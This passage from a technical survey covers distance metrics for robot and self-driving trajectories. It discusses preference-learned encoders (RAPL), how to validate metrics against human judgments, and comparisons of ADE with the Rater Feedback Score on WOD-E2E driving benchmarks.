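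In a study with real users, this improved the robot's predictions of individual preferences, but by much less than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement partly to the interface, which made the robot's movements hard to judge. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against another, so their answers about similarity may have reflected their preferences after all.

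Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, applied a related idea to video. Their method, *Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning* (RAPL), uses people's rankings to adjust the part of a vision model that produces the embeddings, called the *encoder*:

1. A person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst.
2. Sinkhorn's algorithm computes the transport distance d between the embeddings of the best video and those of each of the other two.
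3. A *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for predicting choices, turns the two distances into a probability for the person's ranking: P = exp(−d(best, middle)) / [exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst))].
4. Training adjusts the encoder to make the rankings people gave as probable as possible.
5. The encoder is then fixed. A robot learning the task compares its run with the nearest of several preferred videos, and the transport distance supplies a reward for each step, as in earlier methods.

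In the cup example, a person might rank the expert's path first, the detour on the empty side second, and the detour over the laptop last. With positions as features, both detours are 12 centimeters from the expert's path, so P is 50 percent. Training can raise P only by finding features that separate the two detours. If the distances become 1 and 1.5, P rises to 62 percent, and if they become 1 and 4, it rises to 95 percent.

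The formula assumes that preference rankings reflect similarity, so that the second-best of the three videos resembles the best one more than the worst does. This is reasonable when the best video is good and the others differ from it by different amounts, but less so when all three are bad, because the two least bad may fail in unrelated ways.

### Rewards that missed how the task was done

In the 2023 experiments, a program simulated a person by calculating each video's true reward from a formula and ranking the videos by it. The experiments therefore test whether RAPL can recover a known preference, not whether it works with real people.

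Tian and colleagues gave the simulated person preferences that go beyond finishing the task. In the *avoiding* task, a robot must push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. In the *grouping* task, it must push two objects to the goal together instead of one at a time. The grouping formula subtracts both the distance from the goal to the farther object and the gap between the objects.

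RAPL learned from 150 ranked triplets. In a simple two-dimensional simulator, robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 80 percent of the time at the avoiding task and 60 percent at the grouping task, about as often as robots trained on the true reward. A reward based on TCC embeddings rose as the objects got closer to the goal, even when the robot did something the simulated person disliked. A model that predicted the reward directly from the rankings was fairly competitive in this simulator, but it also gave high rewards to some disliked behavior.

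When Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference, so that only progress mattered, the TCC reward did about as well as RAPL. The TCC embeddings were therefore good enough for judging whether the task got done, but they did not capture a preference about how to do it.

The differences were larger with a simulated Franka robot arm. RAPL reached about 70 percent success at grouping, again close to the result with the true reward, while none of the alternatives got much above 10 percent. Five of the alternatives used the same kind of transport reward as RAPL but with a different encoder. In a harder version, the arm had to group only the rectangular blocks and ignore their colors. RAPL succeeded about 65 percent of the time, and the alternatives stayed around 10 percent or below.

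The next table shows how closely each learned reward followed the true reward over 100 videos, measured by average rank correlation. R3M is an encoder trained on videos of people's everyday activities, and ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. In the Kuka arm results, RAPL and the direct predictor had learned only from videos of the Franka arm.

| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
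|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Predicted directly from rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Transport with MVP, tuned on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Transport with MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Transport with ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Transport with R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

Most off-the-shelf encoders produced rewards almost unrelated to what the simulated person wanted. A more sophisticated transport method would hardly have helped if the embeddings didn't encode whether the blocks were together.

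### When the alignment matters as much

These experiments kept the alignment fixed and changed the encoder, so they can't show which of the two matters more in general. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, kept R3M embeddings fixed and compared different alignments. They collected 500 runs from a robot controller that succeeded about 40 percent of the time, used expert demonstrations to decide which of two short segments was better, and trained the controller to favor the better segments.

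The alignment can make a very large difference even when the features stay the same. On a simple lifting task, success was 21 percent with TemporalOT, well below where the controller had started, and 91 percent with DTW. On the hardest task, hanging up a tool, success was 32 percent with TemporalOT and 30 percent with DTW. The best method overall used a rule from Huey and colleagues that scores how much of the demonstration a run has covered in order. Luu and colleagues scored each segment by how much this coverage increased, which gave 97 percent on lifting and 56 percent on the tool task.

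R3M failed in the grouping experiments but worked well enough for Luu and colleagues, most likely because their tasks involved no preference beyond completion. They checked their labels against the benchmark's own reward, not against people's choices. An encoder can track the stages of a task without capturing whether someone would like how the robot does it.

In other settings, changing the alignment has almost no effect. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) evaluates robot-control models with a score based on distances between pairs of trajectories. Across ten trajectory lengths, the score's correlation with task success (again, not human preference) ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 with DTW and from 0.62 to 0.71 with frames matched by time. DTW changed all 12 models' scores by similar amounts, so their ranking barely changed.

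When people care about how a robot does a task, choosing the features should usually come first, because a missing feature can't be recovered later. If they only want the task finished, an ordinary encoder may be adequate, and the alignment may deserve more attention. Even when the features describe each moment well, the comparison still needs to track the order of those moments.

### Twenty rankings from a real person

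In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues tested RAPL with real feedback on a physical Franka arm. The arm could already do three tasks, but often in ways the user disliked. It put its fingers inside a cup of water instead of using the handle, squeezed the middle of a bag of chips, and picked up a fork by the tines or dropped it into a bowl from too high.

For each task, the end user ranked only 20 sets of videos. RAPL used these rankings to adjust the encoder and then ranked another 200 sets automatically. The researchers used those 200 rankings to fine-tune the arm's controller. Collecting 200 human rankings would have taken about a day per task.

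The user then graded the arm's behavior as good or bad in 15 new arrangements of each task. The table gives the share graded good.

| Training feedback | Cup | Fork | Bag of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original controller) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Direct reward prediction, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
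| Direct reward prediction, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport with R3M | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

RAPL improved performance on all three tasks, most clearly on the cup. The paper's claim that RAPL needs five times less human data comes from comparing its 20 rankings with the 100 human rankings. With 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 is one or two runs, so the two approaches were roughly equal on the cup and the bag. RAPL was probably somewhat worse on the fork.

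These results are more relevant to human preference than the simulated ones, because a real person gave the rankings and judged the outcome. But the paper describes the feedback as coming from "the end-user", and the preferences were simple enough to state in a sentence. It is still unclear whether 20 rankings are enough when people disagree or when the preference is harder to describe.

### Is this just learning a reward?

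If we train the distance on human ratings, we still have to collect them. We could instead use the same ratings to train a model that predicts the reward directly, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. RAPL can therefore be seen as reward learning with an unusual choice of model.

The objection is mostly right about what RAPL is. Its distance is a learned estimate of what someone wants, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other such estimates. The best reply is that RAPL should need less feedback than a direct predictor, which must learn both which features matter and how they combine into a reward. RAPL only has to learn the features, because it assumes that a run is better the closer it is to a preferred demonstration.

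In the simulated grouping task, this assumption seems to have helped a great deal. RAPL's success rate was about 70 percent with 150 rankings, 65 percent with 100, 58 percent with 50 and 45 percent with 25. The direct predictor's success rate was around 10 percent or below with 150 rankings. Doubling them to 300 helped, but it remained well behind RAPL. RAPL may have done better because, according to maps of what influenced each model, it responded mainly to the objects and the goal, while the direct predictor responded strongly to the robot arm and the background.

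The comparison wasn't entirely even, because RAPL's reward also used ten expert demonstrations that the direct predictor didn't have. Some of RAPL's advantage may therefore come from those demonstrations rather than from a better use of the rankings. This doesn't matter much to someone who already has demonstrations, but it weakens the claim that learning the features first is more efficient in itself.

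The assumption also limits RAPL, which gives its highest reward for matching a demonstration. A direct predictor could learn that some behavior is better than any of the demonstrations. Direct prediction may be the better choice when there are plenty of rankings and the demonstrations are poor, but adjusting the distance is more promising when the demonstrations are good and there is time for only a few dozen rankings.

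Bobu and colleagues also argue that different people and tasks can share features that are learned separately. A robot that has learned to account for the laptop can learn from a few more comparisons whether a particular person wants the cup near it. RAPL's rankings mix the features with one person's preferences, so its encoder may not transfer as well to someone who wants the opposite.

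## Testing a distance against human judgments before relying on it

A distance with well-chosen features, or even one trained on people's rankings, is still a guess about what people will prefer. Checking it against a few hundred human choices can often reveal a bad guess, provided that the runs shown and the question asked suit the distance's intended use.

### Use runs from the systems you want to compare

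Real systems rarely fail by jittering around the expert's path. They usually stop early, arrive late or take another route, and a test that includes these failures can show how one distance differs from another. Bad runs made by adding random noise to the expert's path are a weaker test, because more noise means both a larger distance and a worse run, so almost any distance passes.

A noise test also relies on the assumption that the reference is better than any departure from it. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), which studies animated human figures, gives a reason to doubt this. In 120 comparisons between generated clips and recordings of real people doing the same action, viewers preferred the generated clip 62.5 percent of the time and the recording 15.8 percent. The recordings had quality problems that a noise test would not have revealed.

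The runs should also fail in different ways. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, suggest training several agents partway on different rewards and sampling trajectories from all of them. In their small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. A task where agents can fail in more ways will probably need more than 12.

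### Decide what to ask

A metric can agree with people on one question and not on another. Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?*, asked how natural an animated figure's movement looked and, separately, how well it matched a written description. Across five sources of motion, the Fréchet Inception Distance had a correlation of −0.71 with the ratings for matching the description but only −0.27 with those for naturalness. (For a distance, a negative correlation is the good direction.)

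The same issue arises in *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence* (Dietzel and Martin, 2024), where a robot arm imitated a dancer. Twelve people rated motions from four models on nine questions. One variant of DTW scored two of the models better than the other two, and so did the average survey rating. But that average mostly reflects questions about whether the arm looked smooth or lifelike. Three of the four models scored between 2.53 and 2.56 out of 5 on how well the robot had replicated the dancer's movement, which is what the distance is supposed to measure. A random ordering of four models would also put the right two on top one time in six.

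The exact wording of the question seems to matter less than its topic. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of paths in a delivery game. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making. With nine people per group, the answers shifted only slightly, and only the shift toward immediate outcomes was statistically significant. Training people to judge by a particular rule had a larger effect, so a long instruction sheet can shape the answers more than the question does.

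If the aim is to please a car's passengers, "Which of these would you rather ride in?" is a better question for judges than "Which looks more like a human driver?" Judges also need to know the task. The annotators in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* didn't see which action the figure was supposed to perform, so their choices can't show whether it performed that action.

### Collect choices and check whether the judges agree

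Each judge should see two runs of the same scene in random order, without knowing which system made which, and be allowed to answer that neither is better. Several people should judge at least some of the same pairs. *HumanScore* (2026), a set of metrics for human movement in generated video, collected about 1,200 responses but didn't systematically give the same pairs to several people, so it could not estimate how much the judges agreed.

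*Fleiss' kappa* measures agreement among several judges after allowing for luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of pairs of judges who gave the same answer, averaged over the questions. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose five people judge ten pairs of runs. They are unanimous on five pairs, split four to one on three, and split three to two on the other two. Five people form ten pairs of judges. All ten agree when the vote is unanimous, six agree in a four-to-one split, and four agree in a three-to-two split. P is therefore (5 · 1 + 3 · 0.6 + 2 · 0.4)/10, or 0.76. If the judges chose the left and right runs equally often, Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.52.

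Chance produces more agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. If judges each call 90 percent of runs acceptable, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so 90 percent agreement gives a κ of only 0.44.

Disagreement among the judges also limits how well any metric can do. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) makes this point about metrics for generated text. In the example with five judges, a metric that always agreed with the majority would match 86 percent of the individual votes, so an accuracy of 80 percent would be close to the best possible. A low κ may mean that the question was vague or that people want different things. If they want different things, no single distance will suit them all.

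### Compute the metric's agreement

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the run people preferred also has the smaller distance. If the two distances are equal, the pair counts as half right. *Kendall's tau* uses the same counts:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

τ runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and ties count as zero. With these rules, τ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 75 percent gives a τ of 0.5. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives this relation for the case without ties.

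Suppose people prefer the six runs on the line in this order: on pace, delayed, offset, slip, stalled, reversed. Six runs make 15 pairs.

| Distance | Right | Wrong | Tied | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| ADE | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DTW | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Optimal transport | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

This doesn't show that the Fréchet distance is the best of the four. If the points are screw holes, people might rank the offset run just above the reversed one. DTW's τ then rises to 0.87, while Fréchet's falls to 0.60 and ADE's to 0.53. The results depend just as much on the choice of runs. With the original human ranking but without the reversed run, optimal transport's τ rises from 0.20 to 0.70 and overtakes DTW's, which falls to 0.40.

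Another version, *tau-b*, adjusts for ties and can favor metrics that produce many of them. For example, a metric might give the reversed run the worst score and the other five runs identical scores. It orders five pairs correctly and ties ten, so its τ is 0.33, but its tau-b is 0.58, not far below DTW's 0.64. *Ties Matter* (2023) shows that exploiting how tau handles ties can greatly improve a machine translation metric's results in some tests. It recommends using pairwise accuracy and giving credit for a tie when the judges also saw no difference.

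Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 200 independent pairs, an observed accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Pairs that share a scene or a run aren't independent, so the real margin is wider. Resampling whole scenes gives a more accurate estimate of it.

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* ran this kind of test on a large scale. Annotators picked the best of four clips, and the paper paired each pick with each of the three rejected clips. Four simple distances to a recording of the same action matched the human choice on 57 to 63 percent of pairs from one generator and 45 to 60 percent from another, where guessing would get 50. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain these low rates, because they agreed with one another 90 percent of the time in a separate check. A rule about contact between the body and the ground,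 which needs no reference, matched 72 and 70 percent of the choices, and a model trained on the human choices matched 85 and 81 percent.

### Look at the disagreements

Four of optimal transport's five wrong pairs and one of its two ties involve the reversed run, because optimal transport ignores order. Both of DTW's wrong pairs involve the offset run, because DTW adds up a small gap at every step. Removing the run that causes these errors would improve either distance's score without fixing the distance itself.

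The most useful disagreements to examine are those where the metric places one run much closer to the reference but people prefer the other. Errors are less surprising when the two scores are close. In *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, the trained model's two scores were nearly equal in 35 percent of the cases it got wrong, compared with 9 percent of those it got right.

Ties need the same attention. The Fréchet distance orders no pair in the table wrongly, but it gives the slip run and the stalled run the same value. If finishing matters most, that tie may be worse than misordering several pairs of successful runs.

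### Agreement within a system and between systems

A metric can rank one system's runs perfectly and still score the wrong system higher. Here is a made-up example with two driving systems and three runs from each in the same scene.

| System | How it drives | ADE of its runs (meters) | Passengers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smoothly, but half a second late | 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 | 9, 8, 7 |
| B | On time, but too close to cyclists | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 6, 5, 4 |

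Within each system, a larger ADE always goes with a lower rating, so the metric ranks all six pairs correctly. But it ranks all nine pairs that mix the systems incorrectly, because lateness adds several meters to the ADE and passengers hardly mind it. Overall accuracy is 40 percent. Someone who tested the metric only on runs from B would find perfect agreement with the ratings, then use the metric to conclude wrongly that B is better than A.

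A distance can also track human ratings on averages but not on individual clips. Voas and colleagues tested a distance that compares how much the root of the figure's skeleton moves with how much it moves in a recording. Averaged over each source's clips, it had a correlation of −0.93 with people's ratings of how well the motion matched the description. Across individual clips, the correlation was −0.01. Another distance, the average position error of the remaining joints, did poorly on averages (−0.12) but somewhat better on individual clips (−0.21). With only five sources, the correlations between averages could easily be due to chance, but the gap between −0.93 and −0.01 is too large to ignore.

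The test therefore has to match how the distance will be used. A distance used to grade finished systems must rank them as people do, and testing this requires a fair number of systems as well as many runs. *HumanScore* reports rank correlations close to 1 for this use, and rightly claims agreement only on the ranking of models. A distance used to choose among one planner's candidates must agree with human judgments of those candidates within each scene. A distance used as a training reward needs both kinds of agreement, because training changes the system while comparing its runs.

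### Easy pairs make a metric look better

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of runs. In 800 of them, one run is plainly bad, and the metric gets 98 percent right. In the other 200, both runs are good, and it gets 55 percent right. The overall accuracy is 89 percent, but a team using the metric to choose between two good candidates would do little better than chance.

Real metrics can agree with human judgments across all pairs of systems but much less on close pairs. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, studied metrics that compare a machine's summary of a text with a reference summary. The metric BERTScore had a tau of 0.77 with human judgments over all pairs of systems, but 0.42 on the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. When systems differed by less than half a point, the average improvement that papers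 report, the popular metric ROUGE-1 had a tau of only 0.08 on one dataset and 0 on another. Deutsch and colleagues concede that they had few close pairs and perhaps too few human judgments to settle the matter.

Like close pairs of summaries, close pairs of trajectories are harder to judge, as the earlier calculation with random penalties per unit of distance showed. Genua and colleagues' manipulation score also followed ratings less closely once they left out the failed runs.

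Extreme systems distort results. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), an entry that returned the text uncorrected raised the metrics' correlations with human judgments because it was so easy to rank. The remedy is to report accuracy separately for pairs with large, medium and small gaps, and to collect extra human choices for the small ones.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

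When the distance will serve as a reward, the same test can show whether ranking behavior by that reward matches how a person would rank it. Muslimani and colleagues call the resulting measure the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). It is the tau-b between a person's ranking of some trajectories and the ranking of the same trajectories by total reward.

It also covers behavior with uncertain results, which the reward ranks by average total. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a certain safe trip, staying parked, the risky driver and a certain crash) make six pairs. The reward orders five correctly and one wrongly, which gives a TAC of 0.67.

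DTW and its normalized version, nDTW, always rank single runs against one reference in the same order, so they have the same TAC. They may rank averages over several runs differently. A robot that is perfect in nine runs out of ten and fails badly in the tenth averages at least 0.9 on nDTW, because no run can score below zero. That puts it ahead of a robot that reliably scores 0.8. Raw DTW doesn't limit how much one run can worsen the average, so a bad enough failure can put the first robot behind.

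To test whether the coefficient is useful, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water. The practitioners picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient. Their average mental workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own score rather than a person, so the study shows only that practitioners can use the coefficient well when the ranking is reliable.

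A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human choices and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, with one of the researchers acting as the expert. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts when the practitioners had seen the TAC and 20 percent when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, and results varied widely within each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The work was also slow even with the TAC, as participants who had it changed the weights 44 times on average.

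The same paper therefore trains a reward to maximize the coefficient directly. Counting right and wrong pairs gives training no slope to follow, so *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with the average of

y · tanh( α · (G₁ − G₂) ),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two runs' total rewards and y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 otherwise. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for a pair in the right order and −1 for a pair in the wrong order, so the average approaches tau.

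With 148 human choices, rewards learned with Soft-TAC led to landings on the pad in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 50 percent for the usual training objective, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On a hopping robot, Soft-TAC scored 1,011 and the usual objective 991, while training on the true reward scored 2,540. Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where its agents averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7. But the preferences in that test came from lap times, so the result is evidence about how well the method learns, not about what people like.

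Soft-TAC gives little weight to pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong, because tanh is almost flat there. This limits the effect of mistaken labels. But such a pair may also be evidence of a missing feature, so someone should look at these pairs before training.

### Test again after training

Suppose a robot's early attempts include all five runs on the line other than the reversed one. Optimal transport has a τ of 0.70 on those five, which might seem high enough to use it as a reward. Training then finds the reversed run, which gets a perfect score under optimal transport. Adding that run to the test lowers τ to 0.20.

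A reward model's test accuracy is only a rough guide to the results of training with it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that language-model rewards with higher accuracy generally gave better results, but rewards with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Accuracy was more closely related to results when the reward only chose the best of several finished answers than when it trained the model. A metric can also be less reliable on newer systems, even if they weren't trained on it. When *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* included text from GPT-3.5 and fluent human rewrites, many metrics agreed less with human judgments.

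The animation study shows why a repeated test should include a check that the output matches the request. Its researchers used their model of human choices to fine-tune a motion generator for 800 steps, and viewers judged the movement to be improving. But between steps 600 and 800, a measure of whether the figure performed the requested action fell from 0.98 to 0.88. The original annotators had never seen which action was requested, so the model could not learn from their choices that performing it mattered.

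A new test requires new runs from the trained system and new human choices between them, along with asking people whether the system completed the task. The original pairs can only show whether the metric agrees with people about behavior the system may no longer produce.

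## What human ratings of driving show

Several groups have asked people to judge driving plans, so we can check displacement error against human opinion. The results depend a good deal on what each group asked and which plans it showed.

### Three rated trajectories for each scene

Xu and colleagues built the WOD-E2E dataset from rare events, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over near the car. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. From logs covering about 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 0.1 percent of the distance and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, so such events make up roughly 0.03 percent of driving. Rare events are useful for comparing metrics because on an empty road nearly every plan goes straight at a steady speed and scores well on almost any metric.

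People rated trajectories at one moment in each of the 479 validation segments and 1,505 test segments. A motion-prediction model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software picked about a dozen that varied in speed, acceleration and lane changes. Each rater chose three of these. At least one had to be good, and the others had to show different and possibly worse ways to handle the scene. Raters could also see how the other road users moved afterward.

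Raters deducted 2 of the 10 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when faults combined, and the best trajectory in every scene scored at least 6. The rubric is coarse, since a near miss loses the same 2 points as needless braking plus an unnecessary lane change, though few passengers would call those equally bad.

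### Extending three ratings to any plan

The raters never see the plans that models submit later. The *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS) estimates a rating for each plan from its distance to the three trajectories that people did rate. At 3 and 5 seconds, it measures the gap along the road, Δ_lng, and the gap to the side, Δ_lat, and divides each by a tolerance. The tolerances, in meters, depend on the rated trajectory's starting speed:

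| Starting speed | To the side, 3 s | Along the road, 3 s | To the side, 5 s | Along the road, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 6.2 m/s | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.35 | 5.4 |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

Between 1.4 and 11 m/s, the tolerances grow linearly with speed. If τ_lng and τ_lat are the tolerances and s is the trajectory's rating, the plan gets

s · 0.1^max(r − 1, 0), with r = max(Δ_lng/τ_lng, Δ_lat/τ_lat).

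A plan within the tolerance of a trajectory gets that trajectory's full rating. Beyond the tolerance, the score falls by a factor of ten each time r rises by 1. At each of the two times, the plan keeps the highest of its scores against the three trajectories. RFS is the average of those two scores, with a floor of 4, and a system's overall RFS is the average over 11 types of scene.

Suppose the raters gave one of three trajectories a 10, and that trajectory starts at 11 m/s or more. A plan is 0.8 meters from this top-rated trajectory at 3 seconds and 2.7 meters from it at 5 seconds. The other two trajectories are too far from the plan to matter.

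| Direction of the error | r at 3 s | Score at 3 s | r at 5 s | Score at 5 s | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the road | 0.8/4.0 = 0.20 | 10 | 2.7/7.2 = 0.38 | 10 | 10 |
| To the side | 0.8/1.0 = 0.80 | 10 | 2.7/1.8 = 1.50 | 3.2 | 6.6 |

The displacement is identical in both rows, so displacement error can't separate the two plans. RFS penalizes a slightly late car much less than one that has drifted most of the way into the next lane. The same tolerance also applies to a car that stops 7 meters too far along, which is a serious mistake if there is a crosswalk in those 7 meters. Because RFS checks only two moments, a plan that swerves toward a cyclist after one second and is back in line by the third loses no points for the swerve.

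The score falls quickly outside the tolerance. Exceeding it by 40 percent at both times is enough to lower a plan's score from 10 to the floor of 4. Two later papers, *SimWAM* (2026) and *SUV* (2026), explain how the floor works. According to *SimWAM*, it applies after the averaging, and only to plans that don't stay within the tolerance of any one rated trajectory at both times. A plan that closely follows a trajectory rated 2 can therefore score 2, while a plan unlike anything the raters saw scores 4, whether it skillfully avoids a crash or drives into a wall.

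In RFS, only the ratings come from people. The basic tolerances come from an older Waymo benchmark for motion forecasting. According to the rules on Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page, the tolerance along the road is four times wider than in that benchmark because depth estimates from cameras are imprecise, which has little to do with what a passenger would notice. RFS is thus another distance to reference trajectories, but with several references, a human rating for each, and a better treatment of direction. A disagreement between ADE and RFS is good evidence against ADE only if RFS is closer to what people think.

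### Displacement error and RFS rank systems differently

Xu and colleagues plotted ADE against RFS for 19 submissions to Waymo's leaderboard and found only a mild relation. WayNet had one of the best ADEs, 2.8 meters, but a much lower RFS than most submissions. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many submissions and an RFS near the top. The leaderboard measures ADE to the trajectory that raters scored highest, not to the recorded drive, so a badly chosen reference doesn't explain these mismatches.

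Later results show the same pattern. *DriveMA* (2026) and *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which each present a driving model, also list test scores for other systems. Here are twelve systems from their tables, in order of ADE over five seconds:

| System | ADE (meters) | RFS |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 2.65 | 8.04 |
| MindVLA-U1 | 2.66 | 7.87 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 2.67 | 7.91 |
| Swin-Trajectory | 2.81 | 7.54 |
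| DiffusionLTF | 2.89 | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | 2.96 | 7.56 |
| UniPlan | 2.99 | 7.78 |
| NaiveEMMA | 3.02 | 7.53 |
| dVLM-AD | 3.02 | 7.63 |
| HMVLM | 3.07 | 7.74 |
| FROST-Drive | 3.57 | 7.86 |
| LightEMMA | 3.74 | 6.52 |

ADE puts 45 of the 66 pairs in the same order as RFS, 20 in the opposite order, and ties one, for a pairwise accuracy of 69 percent. Most of the agreement comes from pairs that include one of the top three systems or the bottom one. Among the eight systems in between, ADE agrees with RFS on only 8 of 28 pairs, so if RFS is right, choosing among them by ADE would have been worse than choosing at random. However, eight systems with similar scores are a small sample, and FROST-Drive alone accounts for seven of the reversed pairs.

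In one of two checks on RFS, Xu and colleagues improved a baseline model step by step by training it on rare events, giving it more cameras and letting it sample several plans. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39, as they expected, but this doesn't show that people would have noticed the improvement.

In the other check, described in their supplement, Xu and colleagues had a simulated car follow each rated trajectory while other road users reacted to it. They recorded collisions, progress, departures from the road and similar outcomes. The trajectory with the highest RFS was the best by these measures in 82 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the trajectory with the lowest ADE. Picking one of the three trajectories at random would find the best one 33 percent of the time.

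This result clearly favors RFS, but nobody made new choices between trajectories. The car also drove the same trajectories that people had rated, so its RFS was in most cases just the rater's own score. The test therefore supports the ratings but provides little evidence about the tolerances and the decay, which extend those ratings to a new plan.

### Displacement error and driving in a simulator

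Researchers questioned displacement error well before WOD-E2E. An *open-loop* test only compares a plan with a recording, while in closed-loop simulation the plan moves the simulated car. Codevilla and colleagues reported in 2018 that two models with the same error on recorded driving could drive very differently in a simulator. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that accurately forecasting a human driver's path and driving well in closed loop were largely separate skills.

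Newer results suggest that the relation depends on how the simulator scores driving. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* tests six models in both open loop and closed loop. The table gives each model's open-loop ADE over three seconds, averaged over six plans per scene, and two closed-loop scores based on how far the car travels between incidents. One score counts every incident, and the other counts only those the car caused.

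| Model | ADE (meters) | Score, all incidents | Score, at-fault incidents | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 67% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, before reinforcement learning | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 54% |
| SimWAM | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 62% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0, after reinforcement learning | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 48% |
| DriveWAM | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 35% |

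When every incident counts, ADE orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly. When only at-fault incidents count, it orders 7 correctly, about as many as guessing would. Four of these eight errors involve DriveWAM, which often stands still or creeps forward. This keeps it far from the recorded path, but it seldom causes an incident, so its at-fault score is the second best. A passenger who wanted to get somewhere might well prefer the models that ADE ranks above it. The error on the two Alpamayo models is more troubling, because Alpamayo-1.5 stays closer to recorded driving than Alpamayo-R1 but does worse on both scores.

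Displacement can also mislead when comparing versions of one model. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, studied Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans, and varied how strongly that reasoning influenced the plan. Removing the reasoning lowered a combined displacement error by 3.3 percent. But in closed loop, the version without reasoning passed 243 of 300 scenes and caused 21 collisions, while the original passed 252 and caused 13. In the other comparisons, the two kinds of test agreed. A controller that adjusted the influence at each planning step cut displacement by 16.5 percent and passed 262 scenes. They ran each scene only once per version, so a gap of nine or ten scenes could partly be luck.

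### Asking whether a plan adds a threat

Simulators can count collisions but can't measure whether a plan would have frightened a cyclist, so Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, went back to human judges. Their test, *FluidTest*, came out in June 2026 and uses 151 WOD-E2E validation scenes. They left out scenes with a very uncertain future, scenes where the expert only held a constant speed, and scenes with bad camera data.

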